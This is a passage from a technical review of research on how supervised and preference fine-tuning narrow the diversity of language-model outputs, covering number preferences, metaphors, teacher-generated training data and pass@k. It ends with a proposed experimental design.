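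The food column also shows an effect that the paper's conclusion plays down. One unusual example per topic reduced the leading image's average share from 43% to 26%, even though the model did not copy the example. The LoRA runs showed a smaller fall, from 39% to 32%. Some of the effect may be chance variation between training runs, but the result makes the researchers' doubt about diversifying SFT data look premature.

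The favourites in the table come from a model that had already gone through SFT, so Fortier and colleagues tested base models separately. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", the Llama base model called time a river in 87% of its metaphors. With a plain opening, it used many different images. Using three well-known metaphors as worked examples led to "river" or "thief" 99% of the time, while using three less conventional ones led to other images 71% of the time.

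A base model can have strong favourites under some prompts, but they don't reliably predict the favourites after tuning. With the assistant-style opening, the Llama base model's most common image matched the tuned model's for time (river) and doubt (shadow), but not for nostalgia, language or hope.

The same paper compared the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 on 100 open-ended questions. The average cosine similarity between answers was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT. The comparison left out base models, so it can't show how much of this similarity came from SFT. In Tülu 3 8B, similarity rose from 0.71 after SFT to 0.80 after DPO, so DPO clearly made answers more similar.

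### Number habits that base models lack

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about random numbers. It calculates the exact probability that a model answers with each whole number from 1 to N. For each of a number's two usual spellings, with and without a leading space, it multiplies the token probabilities by the probability that the model then stops, and then adds the two results. Without the stopping term, the probability of "1" would include cases in which the model goes on to write "17".

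The base models saw two worked examples before the question, and the tuned models' replies began with "Answer: ", so that both had to give a number immediately. Ansari measured the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each number's probability and 1/N. For numbers up to 30, it ranges from 0 (all numbers equally likely) to 0.967 (always the same number). The table shows six of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models.

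| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Most likely number, base | Most likely number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

All 15 tuned models spread probability less evenly across the numbers than their base models did, but the favourite number stayed the same in only three pairs. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. Qwen3 1.7B is the clearest case where tuning did not simply strengthen an existing favourite. Its base model favoured 17, at 18%, but the tuned model gave 17 a probability of 0.04% and answered 15 more than 99% of the time.

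Tuning strengthened an existing tendency to avoid the ends of the range, 1 and N. Base models already chose them only 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as an average number in between, and the tuned models almost never chose them. The avoidance of round numbers seems to be new, because the base models gave multiples of 10 about their fair share of probability (0.92 to 1.12 times), while the tuned models gave them 0.12 times their share or less. The evidence for this is best for numbers up to 100, where nine multiples of 10 lie between the ends of the range, compared with only two for numbers up to 30.

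The study compares base models only with released tuned models, so it can't show whether the new habits appeared during SFT or at another stage. Many of the base models also had no strong favourite. The OLMo 2 base model's most likely number, 19, had a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% if every number were equally likely, so it means little that the tuned model favoured a different number.

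Ansari also used only one prompt format for the base models. Under Samanta's account, different wording might bring out a distribution that already avoids round numbers. Ansari suggests that tuned models could have learned human number habits from their post-training data, but considers this untestable, saying that none of the models' data is public. However, OLMo 2's post-training data is public.

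### Where in an answer the probability concentrates

The studies above look only at short answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured concentration along longer ones. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token, in natural units).

One study compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks such as news and story writing, with 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and by up to a factor of ten at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 249,000 equally likely openings, and one of 1.2 to about 2.5.

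A one-word answer consists entirely of these first positions, so one-word tests may show a greater loss of variety than tests with longer texts. The branching factor also usually fell as an answer continued, in both base and tuned models. Yang and colleagues attribute that decline mainly to models conditioning on their own earlier text, and say that tuning affects the decline's level and steepness.

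They also started base models' answers with short phrases in the style of a tuned model, and the branching factor dropped quickly. They hypothesise that tuning steers a model toward openings such as "Sure", which lead to narrow continuations that the base model already had. This agrees with the effect of "Sure! Happy to help" on metaphors.

The opening of the reply can't explain all of the difference, though, because tuned models were still much more concentrated than base models when Ansari fixed the opening for both. A low branching factor also doesn't show which answer is the favourite. It could be low both for a base model that nearly always calls time a thief and for a tuned version that nearly always calls it a river. Yang and colleagues also compared only base and final models.

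### What each account explains

The strengthening account fits best where the prompt has a conventional answer. "Oak" and "time is a river" were already likely in base models, and SFT made them more dominant. The account also explains how a model can develop favourites on topics that its SFT data never mentions, as in the metaphor experiment.

The idea that tuning strengthens existing favourites works less well for arbitrary choices such as random numbers, where a base model may have only weak preferences. The tuned models' favourite numbers were mostly different, and their avoidance of round numbers had no visible source in the base models. Even among conventional categories, training after pretraining can change the favourite. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2, both in Parikh's study, share a pretraining run, but their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. V3.2's answers were much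 more scattered, so with eight answers per prompt some of those differences are probably noise.

The amount of training data also matters. In the metaphor experiment, an unlikely image needed five to seven copies to take hold, while a likely one needed only one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* similarly finds that more examples bring a model's diversity closer to that of the target data, whether the model started out too narrow or too varied. Most likely, SFT can create favourites but needs far fewer examples to strengthen existing ones.

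A base model's favourite answers may not come from ordinary web text. Olmo 3's base model, for example, had already trained on instruction data during midtraining. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, whose base model settled on common metaphors with less prompting than the other base models did.

OLMo 2 7B would suit a direct test because its checkpoints and SFT data are public and both Samanta and Ansari have already studied it. A researcher could calculate the exact probability of each number for its base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, using all 100 opening phrases. If the base model didn't avoid round numbers with any of the phrases but the SFT checkpoint did, supervised training would have created the habit. If only the later checkpoints avoided them, preference or reward training would have created it.

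## Comparing models tuned on teacher-generated and human-written answers

If supervised training can create favourite answers, it matters who wrote the training data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Olmo 3 Think's large loss of diversity at SFT to "completion homogeneity": its two teacher models wrote answers that were too much alike. Comparing the Think and Instruct lineages can't test this explanation, because they differ in too many other ways.

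To test directly whether the source of the answers affects diversity, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on human-written answers and another on a teacher model's answers to the same prompts. They would then sample many answers per prompt from both copies and the base model. If the copy trained on the teacher's answers lost much more diversity, the source of the answers would be responsible. If both lost about the same amount, supervised fine-tuning itself would more likely be the cause.

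A search of the literature found no study that made this comparison, though one may exist. Suitable data are available. People wrote the answers in Dolly, OpenAssistant, LIMA and No Robots, while language models wrote those in Alpaca and UltraChat. The Tülu 3 mixture contains both kinds. But Alpaca and LIMA, for example, also differ in their prompts, number of examples and answer length, so comparing models tuned on them would not isolate the effect of who wrote the answers.

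Studies of SFT and diversity usually include only one kind of data. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tuned models from several families, including three models that had only been pretrained, on Alpaca or UltraFeedback. They report that SFT narrowed the outputs, but they had no human-written data for comparison. Kirk and colleagues trained on human-written summaries, but they did not measure the base model or train a second copy on a teacher's summaries.

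*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) compared real data with model-written data at seven levels of diversity, though it measured test loss, not the variety of the tuned model's answers. More varied data lowered the loss, but generated data produced a worse model than real data even when they were more varied. Variety in the training answers is therefore not enough if they differ from real answers in other ways.

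### The nearest published comparison

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, came closest to the ideal experiment because they kept the prompts fixed. They used Dolly, which has about 15,000 prompts with human-written answers, and set aside a tenth for testing. For the "single-source" data, a Llama 3.1 model answered every training prompt. For the "multi-source" data, they split the prompts at random into four equal parts and had a different model answer each part, including the same Llama. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 Instruct, at 8B and 70B, on the human, single-source or multi-source answers.

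The table gives results for answers to the test prompts. Perplexity here is the original Llama model's average uncertainty about each token of the tuned model's answers, so 1 means the original model predicted every token with certainty. The lexical scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean less repeated wording. The 8B and 70B models each had teachers of similar size to their own.

| Model and training answers | Perplexity | Lexical diversity within an answer | Lexical diversity across answers | Semantic diversity |
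|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further tuning | 1.30 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| 8B, one teacher | 1.26 | 73.1 | 53.7 | 0.957 |
| 8B, four teachers | 1.38 | 75.5 | 53.0 | 0.953 |
| 8B, human | 2.68 | 76.6 | 52.1 | 0.968 |
| 70B, no further tuning | 1.20 | 78.1 | 58.4 | 0.952 |
| 70B, one teacher | 1.15 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| 70B, four teachers | 1.26 | 77.4 | 58.9 | 0.955 |
| 70B, human | 2.41 | 80.6 | 61.5 | 0.970 |

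Human-written answers changed the models by far the most, but the perplexity figures don't show that the output became more diverse. A model that always gave the same unusual answer would also have high perplexity. Human data gave the lowest lexical score across answers at 8B and the highest at 70B. Schaffelder and Gatt found no significant differences in semantic diversity. None of the measures compares several answers to the same prompt, so the study doesn't test per-prompt diversity.

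Some of the extra perplexity may come from poor answers. On a set of harmful questions, a Llama 70B judge rated the 8B model trained on human data 2.79 out of 5 for quality and the single-source version 4.92. One of the human-trained model's replies was a list of 52 nearly identical tips. But the judge may have been biased against human-style writing, since in a separate test the same Llama model almost never chose a human-written summary over a model-written one.

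The experiment also started from instruct models that had already been through SFT and preference training, so it can show how further tuning changes a model whose outputs are already less diverse, but not how much diversity a base model would lose.

### Tuning on many people's answers

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), which uses only human data, gives a clearer account of what SFT does to diversity. The data come from surveys and programming problems, for which many people have answered the same question.

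The comparison between each model and people uses the collision ratio, which is the model's collision probability (the chance that two independent answers match) divided by the human one. Suppose people choose among three survey options with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that chooses the same options with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% has a collision probability of 0.665. The collision ratio is 0.665 / 0.38 = 1.75, so two of the model's answers are 1.75 times as likely to match as two people's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal diversity, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

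The surveys were the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), both from the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many countries. Each prompt described a person's age, sex, education and other characteristics, gave a question with lettered options and asked for one letter. Skobelev and colleagues read the probability of each letter from the model, which avoids sampling noise. They compared these probabilities with the answers of real respondents in the same demographic group, using only groups with at least 60 answers to the question.

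The programming test used Project CodeNet, a collection of human submissions to contest problems. The training data were accepted Python programs, and 32 programs per problem were then drawn from each model at temperature 1. Because whole programs rarely match exactly, a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on the edit distance between syntax trees, replaced the exact-match test.

The table gives the median collision ratio before tuning and after tuning on all the data. The code column includes only problems for which a model generated at least two parseable programs both before and after tuning.

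| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.035 → 0.971 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.637 → 0.974 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.740 → 0.915 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.844 → 1.003 |

Three of the four models began 1.6 to 2.9 times as repetitive as the survey respondents and ended almost at the human level. On code, both Qwen models began more varied than people and both Gemma models began less varied, and all four ended closer to the human level.

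Small amounts of data could move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5 2B began at the human level on the GSS, but its ratio rose to as much as 2.22 at small sample sizes. Above roughly 3,000 examples, where an example is one person's answer to one question, every survey median stayed within 10% of 1.

A model could reach the right level of diversity while favouring the wrong answers, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and the respondents'. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before tuning and between 0.06 and 0.11 afterwards. The models therefore learned which answers people give as well as how widely those answers vary. The ratios also stayed close to the human level, between 1.03 and 1.08, for respondents held out of both training and validation.

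The code results are less reliable because the similarity score covers only programs that parse. The share of Qwen3.5 4B programs that parsed rose from 13.5% before tuning to 89.7% after. Qwen3.5 4B's chat template turns on reasoning by default and Qwen3.5 2B's does not, so the two models' starting ratios aren't directly comparable. A model's program can also parse and still be wrong, whereas all the human programs had passed the contest's tests.

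### Why a closer fit limits the gap

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in collision probability can't exceed the square root of a KL divergence:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model).

This KL divergence measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than a perfect model would. The proof has four steps:

1. Draw two answers independently and score the pair 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The collision probability is the average score.
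2. Now draw the pairs from the model instead of from people. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs.
4. The divergence for a pair of independent answers is twice the divergence for one answer. The two and the half cancel, which leaves √KL.

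In the three-option example, the KL divergence is 0.25, so the bound allows a gap of at most 0.50. The actual gap is 0.665 − 0.38 = 0.285. If training lowered the divergence to 0.01, the gap could be at most 0.10, so the model's collision probability would lie between 0.28 and 0.48.

In SFT, the training loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant if the training answers are a large sample from the same people, so the gap in diversity must close as the loss approaches its minimum. The same argument applies to the similarity score for code.

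The bound weakens as answers get longer. KL divergence adds up over the tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token gives a limit of 0.10 for a one-token answer and 1.00 for a 100-token answer. Collision probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so a limit of 1.00 rules out nothing. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is of little use for their code results, where programs can run to hundreds of tokens.

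A separate formula explains why the gap can go either way when data are limited. Averaged over repeated training runs, and for a single choice of token,

C(model) − C(people) = variance + squared bias + alignment.

Variance raises the collision probability even if the runs are right on average. Suppose people choose evenly between two answers, and two training runs give splits of 70/30 and 30/70. The average is 50/50, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50. Squared bias can likewise only raise the collision probability. The alignment term is positive if the runs on average give too much probability to the answers that people already favour, and negative if they give those answers too little. A negative alignment term can make a model's answers more varied than people's.

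Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no inherent bias toward narrowing, but narrowing was still the usual result in their simulations. They trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose exact probabilities they knew. The models for one language started from random weights. They were too varied only with the least data, and too repetitive at most sample sizes. The models for the other language had already learned to favour a few common tokens, and after training on 500 sequences they were about 4.5 times as repetitive as the target.

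### Why the surveys don't settle the question

The survey and code experiments all began with instruction-tuned models, which the paper calls "base" models because they had not yet had its own fine-tuning. The results show that SFT can restore variety to a model that earlier training has narrowed. They don't show how SFT affects a model that hasn't been instruction-tuned, which usually starts out more varied.

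The data also have far more answers per question than an instruction dataset. The full GSS training set has about 4.7 million examples for 376 questions, or roughly 12,500 answers per question, while Dolly has one. With thousands of answers, the model can learn the spread directly, whereas with one it has to infer the spread from answers to other prompts. Because all the survey questions also appeared in training, the check on new respondents doesn't test whether a model would give suitably varied answers to a new question.

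No model in the study was trained on a teacher's answers, but the theory predicts that SFT on thousands of teacher answers per prompt would pull the student toward the teacher's level of diversity, because the teacher's answers would be the target. If those answers varied little, the student's would too, even if training worked perfectly.

Schaffelder and Gatt also measured how well each tuned model predicted held-out human answers, which is related to the KL divergence because the variety of the human answers is fixed. The 8B Llama's average perplexity on these answers was 8.3 before tuning, 11.0 after training on one teacher's answers, 6.9 after training on four teachers' answers and 4.3 after training on human answers. Training on four teachers therefore moved the model closer to human writing, while training on one moved it further away. The bound can't be used to infer output diversity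 from these results because the answers are too long.

### Number of teachers, relatedness and style

If several teachers answer prompts at random and the student learns the mixture perfectly, the effect of adding teachers is easy to calculate. With m teachers, two answers to a prompt come from the same teacher with probability 1/m, so

chance of a match = (1/m) × match rate within a teacher + (1 − 1/m) × match rate between teachers.

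Suppose two answers from one teacher match 60% of the time. Using four teachers lowers the overall rate to only 52.5% if answers from different teachers match 50% of the time, but to 22.5% if they match 10% of the time. Adding teachers helps only to the extent that their answers differ, so closely related teachers add little.

Using several teacher models would probably give a moderate benefit. Qiu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.101 between answers from the same model and 0.176 between answers from different models. At those distances, training answers from four typical models would have an average distance of 0.157, which is 56% more than answers from a single model. Adding more such models couldn't raise the average above 0.176.

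The calculation also assumes that the prompt doesn't reveal which teacher answered it. Schaffelder and Gatt met this condition by assigning prompts at random. Olmo 3 Think's developers did not, because they gave its two teachers different kinds of prompts. A student can learn which teacher answers which kind, so having two teachers may add little variety.

Schaffelder and Gatt's results don't show whether the number of teachers or their relatedness to the student matters more, because both changed together. In the single-source runs shown in the table, the student was its own teacher. It generated the answers at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, so it trained on a sharpened version of its own output, which would be expected to become less diverse. Llama's answers also had the least varied wording of any model in its size group. Three of the four teachers in the multi-source data came from other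 families, so the improvement could come from using unrelated teachers, teachers with more varied wording, or several teachers.

Uniform style is a third possible cause. The teachers' answers averaged 243 tokens, compared with 79 for the human answers, and used a smaller vocabulary. Schaffelder and Gatt's fitted vocabulary growth curves imply about 64,000 different words in a million tokens of human answers, but only about 43,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. A student could copy this style and still vary its ideas, or it could lose ideas because a standard opening leads to standard content.

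Having a teacher rewrite human answers in its own style could separate style from content, since the answers would share a style but keep their human ideas. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) had a model rewrite real records to remove toxic text. The rewritten set was slightly more varied than the original and much more varied than conversations that a model had generated freely.

The loss function could also cause narrowing, whether a teacher model or a person wrote the answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give an example with four possible tokens at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the training answer contains the third token, one step of ordinary training raises its raw score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes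 "tea" less likely, although "I like tea" also makes sense.

Li and colleagues changed the loss so that training eases off once the target token is the most likely, instead of pushing its probability toward 1. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, this method, called GEM, scored 5 points higher than ordinary training on chat and 8 points higher on code when the model could make repeated attempts. This is evidence that the loss matters as well as the data. Human-written answers would not avoid the problem if each prompt had only one answer, although a more varied dataset might offset some of it.

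### A design for the missing experiment

The experiment needs a base model and one set of prompts for the arms below. Dolly is a convenient source of prompts because it already includes human answers.

| Arm | Training answers | Comparison that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Human | One human answer per prompt | With the base model, the effect of SFT on human data |
| One teacher | One answer per prompt from a model unrelated to the student | With the human arm, the effect of who wrote the answers |
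| Four related teachers | Models from one family, assigned to prompts at random | With one teacher, the effect of number alone |
| Four unrelated teachers | Models from four families, assigned at random | With four related teachers, the effect of relatedness |
| Rewritten human answers | The single teacher rewrites the human answers and keeps their content | With the human arm, the effect of style |
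| Student's own family | One answer per prompt from an instruct model built on the same base | With one teacher, the effect of teacher and student being related |

Each teacher should get a length limit based on the human answer. Otherwise its arm would train on about three times as many tokens, and any difference could come from length or from the amount of training. The teachers should also use the same sampling settings, preferably temperature 1 with no top-p cut, so that sampling doesn't narrow the training data. Each arm needs several training runs because a single run can produce a narrower or more varied model by chance.

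The main measure should be per-prompt diversity on prompts that none of the arms trained on. For stories, Peeperkorn and colleagues provide a useful human reference, with 50 human-written stories for each of 53 prompts. People should judge quality, because the Llama judge rates model-written text higher, which would favour the teacher arms.

CodeNet would allow a second experiment on the number of answers per prompt. It has about 1.8 million accepted Python submissions for 3,113 problems, an average of 577 each, though some are revisions by the same person. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on one human program per problem and another on 50, keeping the total number of examples the same, and then repeat this with programs from a teacher model. If output diversity fell in both copies trained on one program per problem but in neither copy trained on 50, the main cause would be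 having only one answer per prompt. If it fell in both copies trained on the teacher's programs but in neither copy trained on human programs, the main cause would be the teacher's lack of variety.

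## Separating lost errors from lost variety

A model that makes fewer mistakes usually scores lower on diversity, because a question often has many wrong answers and few right ones. Suppose a base model answers a mathematics question 16 times, getting it right 8 times and making a different mistake in each of the other 8 answers. If SFT raises the number of correct answers to 15, most of the variety disappears, even if the model still uses every correct method it used before. Researchers have to measure the diversity of the correct answers separately to find out whether SFT also removed good alternatives.

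### Comparing all answers with correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues did this for the six Olmo 3 tasks on which a program can check the answers. They calculated the SBERT distance over all 16 answers to a prompt, Dₐ, and then over the correct answers only, D꜀, which requires at least two correct answers. Comparing the two falls shows how much of the loss remains once the errors are gone:

share that persists = fall in D꜀ / fall in Dₐ.

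In the example above, suppose that correct answers are 0.10 apart and that any pair containing a wrong answer is 0.25 apart. The base model's 8 correct answers form 28 of the 120 pairs, so Dₐ is 0.215. The SFT checkpoint's 15 correct answers form 105 pairs, so Dₐ is 0.119. Diversity has fallen by 45%, although the correct answers are as far apart as before. If the correct answers had also moved closer together, to 0.06 apart, Dₐ would be 0.084. Dₐ would then have fallen by 0.131 and D꜀ by 0.04, so about 30% of the loss would remain when only correct answers are compared.

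The shares for Olmo 3 vary widely:

| Task | Share of the fall that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% |
| GSM8K, MATH-Algebra and MATH-Geometry | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 38% |
| HumanEval | Under 10% |

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this range. An IFEval answer is correct if it follows a format, and its content can vary freely, so removing the failures removes little of the variety. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety came from programs that failed.

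Karouzos and colleagues don't say which checkpoint these shares describe, so multiplying them by the loss at SFT isn't justified. The shares are still a reason for caution about the stage results. For example, much of Think's loss of diversity on HumanEval at SFT may have been an improvement, because many more of its programs worked.

The HumanEval figure is also the least reliable. A prompt counts only if the model solved it at least twice, so the base model is measured on few prompts, mostly easy ones, and the tuned model on many more. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts that both models solved at least twice.

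The choice of metric matters here too, because SBERT may miss some narrowing in how the programs work. Among Think's correct HumanEval programs, the average syntax-tree distance was 0.53, which Karouzos and colleagues contrast with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models. The 0.89 figure comes from MBPP, however, so the gap mixes differences between models with differences between tasks.

On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi Score of 1.7, so even they were not very varied. Think and Instruct scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. The Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of answers, and the base model had only about 8.5 correct answers per prompt, compared with about 15 for the tuned models. The base model's correct answers were therefore probably more varied, though only slightly.

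Length can also distort a comparison of only correct solutions. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics either with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, or with supervised training on the model's own shortest correct solution. Among correct solutions, the proportion of distinct three-word sequences was 0.44 for the GRPO model and 0.51 for the supervised one. The GRPO model's solutions were longer, which lowers this metric, but the gap remained when Rath and colleagues cut all the solutions to 157 words (0.46 against 0.53).

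Over training, the number of distinct final answers per problem fell by 1.30 with GRPO and rose by 0.56 with supervised training. In a comparison of exactly four wrong answers per problem, the two models differed by less than 3%, so most of the original gap came from the GRPO model making fewer mistakes. The study gives no correct-only score for the starting model, so it can't show whether supervised training changed the variety of correct solutions.

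### Voting and repeated attempts

The GSM8K results for majority voting show how useful the lost variety was. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56%, but raised the final Think model's by only 0.4 points, from 93%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical answers, but its high accuracy also left at most 7 points to gain. Varied correct solutions don't directly help a vote, since they all give the same number. Voting helps when the wrong answers are spread out. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win. The base model therefore benefited largely from the variety of its errors, and it was still less accurate with 16 attempts than Think with one. Think-SFT already answered 92% correctly, so most of the room for voting to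 help was gone by the end of SFT.

Comparing models at equal accuracy gives better evidence that narrowing has a drawback. On MATH-Algebra, Think with its reasoning suppressed and the mathematics version of RL-Zero were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were twice as diverse. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question tended to elicit.

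Pass@k needs care as a measure of diversity. For one problem it equals

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. As Rath and colleagues point out, the formula has no term for how the correct answers differ. A model that uses one method and a model that uses ten have the same pass@k if both succeed equally often. Averaged over many problems, pass@k also depends on how evenly success is spread, which is why it can fall while pass@1 rises.

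Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found this pattern within the supervised stage in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, on 30,000 rephrased mathematics questions for ten passes through the data, and sampled 100 solutions per test question. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. In Gemma, the proportions of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic steps also fell. The paper gives the detail behind *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper from the same group.

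The measured effect of SFT therefore depends on when developers stop training, because early and late checkpoints can differ in diversity as well as accuracy. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of a late checkpoint with those of the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch. The resulting model had higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and recovered almost all of the lost pass@k, so the late checkpoint's loss of variety was reversible.

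Later reward training seems unlikely to restore the variety lost in SFT. In a simplified model with several equally good answers, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves those answers in the proportions that SFT gave them. Without the penalty, it eventually settles on one of them.

Pass@k does not always fall. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 114,000 reasoning examples from many subjects, pass@16 and pass@32 improved more slowly but did not drop. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared reward-trained models with their starting models and found that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. This contradicts a general claim that reasoning training lowers pass@k, but it provides little evidence about SFT and doesn't cover the larger values of k at which losses tend to appear.

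Pass@k at large k is sensitive to problems that a model almost never solves. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@256 is 92%. If training reduces that chance to zero, pass@1 on the problem falls by one point and pass@256 by 92. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in reward training on mathematics. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems the base model could not solve became solvable during training, but a larger number were lost, so a falling average can hide gains on individual problems.

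### Counting every solution to a puzzle

Most tasks have no complete list of correct answers, so researchers can measure only the variety they happen to sample. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this problem by using Countdown, a puzzle whose solutions a program can list in full. The player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − (5 + 7) work. Coverage is the share of a puzzle's solutions a model finds in 320 attempts, so wrong answers can't inflate it.

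Zhou and Li compared a published GRPO run with supervised models that they trained from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The supervised training data had one to eight solutions per problem, all found by a program.

| Model | Solutions taught per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, early (step 25) | None | 12% | 75% | 47% |
| GRPO, late (step 450) | None | 43% | 62% | 27% |
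| SFT | 1 | 12% | 86% | 47% |
| SFT | 2 | 22% | 89% | 55% |
| SFT | 4 | 33% | 92% | 71% |
| SFT | 8 | 29% | 90% | 77% |

Zhou and Li emphasize that SFT kept more than twice the coverage of the late GRPO model (71% against 27%). That result comes from training on four solutions per problem, chosen to begin in different ways. With one solution per problem, the supervised model had about the same coverage and pass@1 as the early GRPO model. It was more varied than the late GRPO model but had learned much less. These results are better evidence for the value of training on several answers per prompt than for a general advantage of SFT. The experiment also started from an instruction-tuned model, so it doesn't show what SFT does to a base model.

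The variety did not seem to last under reward training. When Zhou and Li trained the four-solution model further with GRPO for 500 steps, the entropy of its responses fell to 0.085 nats, close to that of a single fixed response. They give no coverage figure for that model.

A separate PPO run tested whether the model could still carry out the solutions it had stopped producing. An early checkpoint had used 28 opening moves, such as "4 ×", that a late one never used in 320 attempts. When given one of these openings, the late checkpoint completed a valid solution from it 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the early one. The late checkpoint had therefore stopped using these openings without losing the ability to complete them. The same test on base and SFT checkpoints would show whether supervised training also leaves unused methods intact.

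Zhou and Li also present Olmo 3 as a case in which accuracy rises without a loss of breadth. On six mathematics benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation was 1.19 nats after SFT, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after RLVR. Their comparison has no Olmo base model, so it shows that entropy was stable after SFT but not what SFT removed.

### Several ideas in one answer

No program can check whether advice or a discussion is correct, and differences in answer length further complicate the comparison. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity in tuned models comes from two harmless changes. They find that the models stop giving irrelevant or unhelpful answers and write longer answers that combine the content of several base-model answers. "Overton pluralism" refers to a single answer that presents the range of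 reasonable views.

Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. A base model might suggest a darker room in one reply, less coffee in another and a regular bedtime in a third. A tuned model might give all three suggestions every time. The distance between the tuned model's replies would be close to zero, but a user who asks once would learn more from it than from the base model.

To test this explanation, a researcher can count the distinct ideas in an average reply and in the whole set of 16 replies. If the SFT checkpoint gives more ideas per reply than the base model and the whole set contains as many, SFT has only put more ideas into each reply. If the whole set contains fewer, SFT has removed some ideas. The number of ideas per reply may depend heavily on the training answers, so a student trained on long teacher answers, like Schaffelder and Gatt's, could appear less varied partly because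 each reply covers more.

Lake and colleagues' explanation doesn't work for every request. A story can't contain the other stories the model might have written, and a list of views that is identical every time still puts the same views first. The explanation is most plausible for informational questions and least plausible for creative writing and random choices.

### Variety among good answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, by Shypula and colleagues, uses a quality-adjusted metric called effective semantic diversity, which gives little credit to poor answers, however unusual. The study compares Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with the Tülu SFT and preference-tuned models built from them, and also includes Meta's own tuned models.

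For stories, a language model scores the quality V of each story and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The diversity of a pair is

V₁ × V₂ × (1 − similarity).

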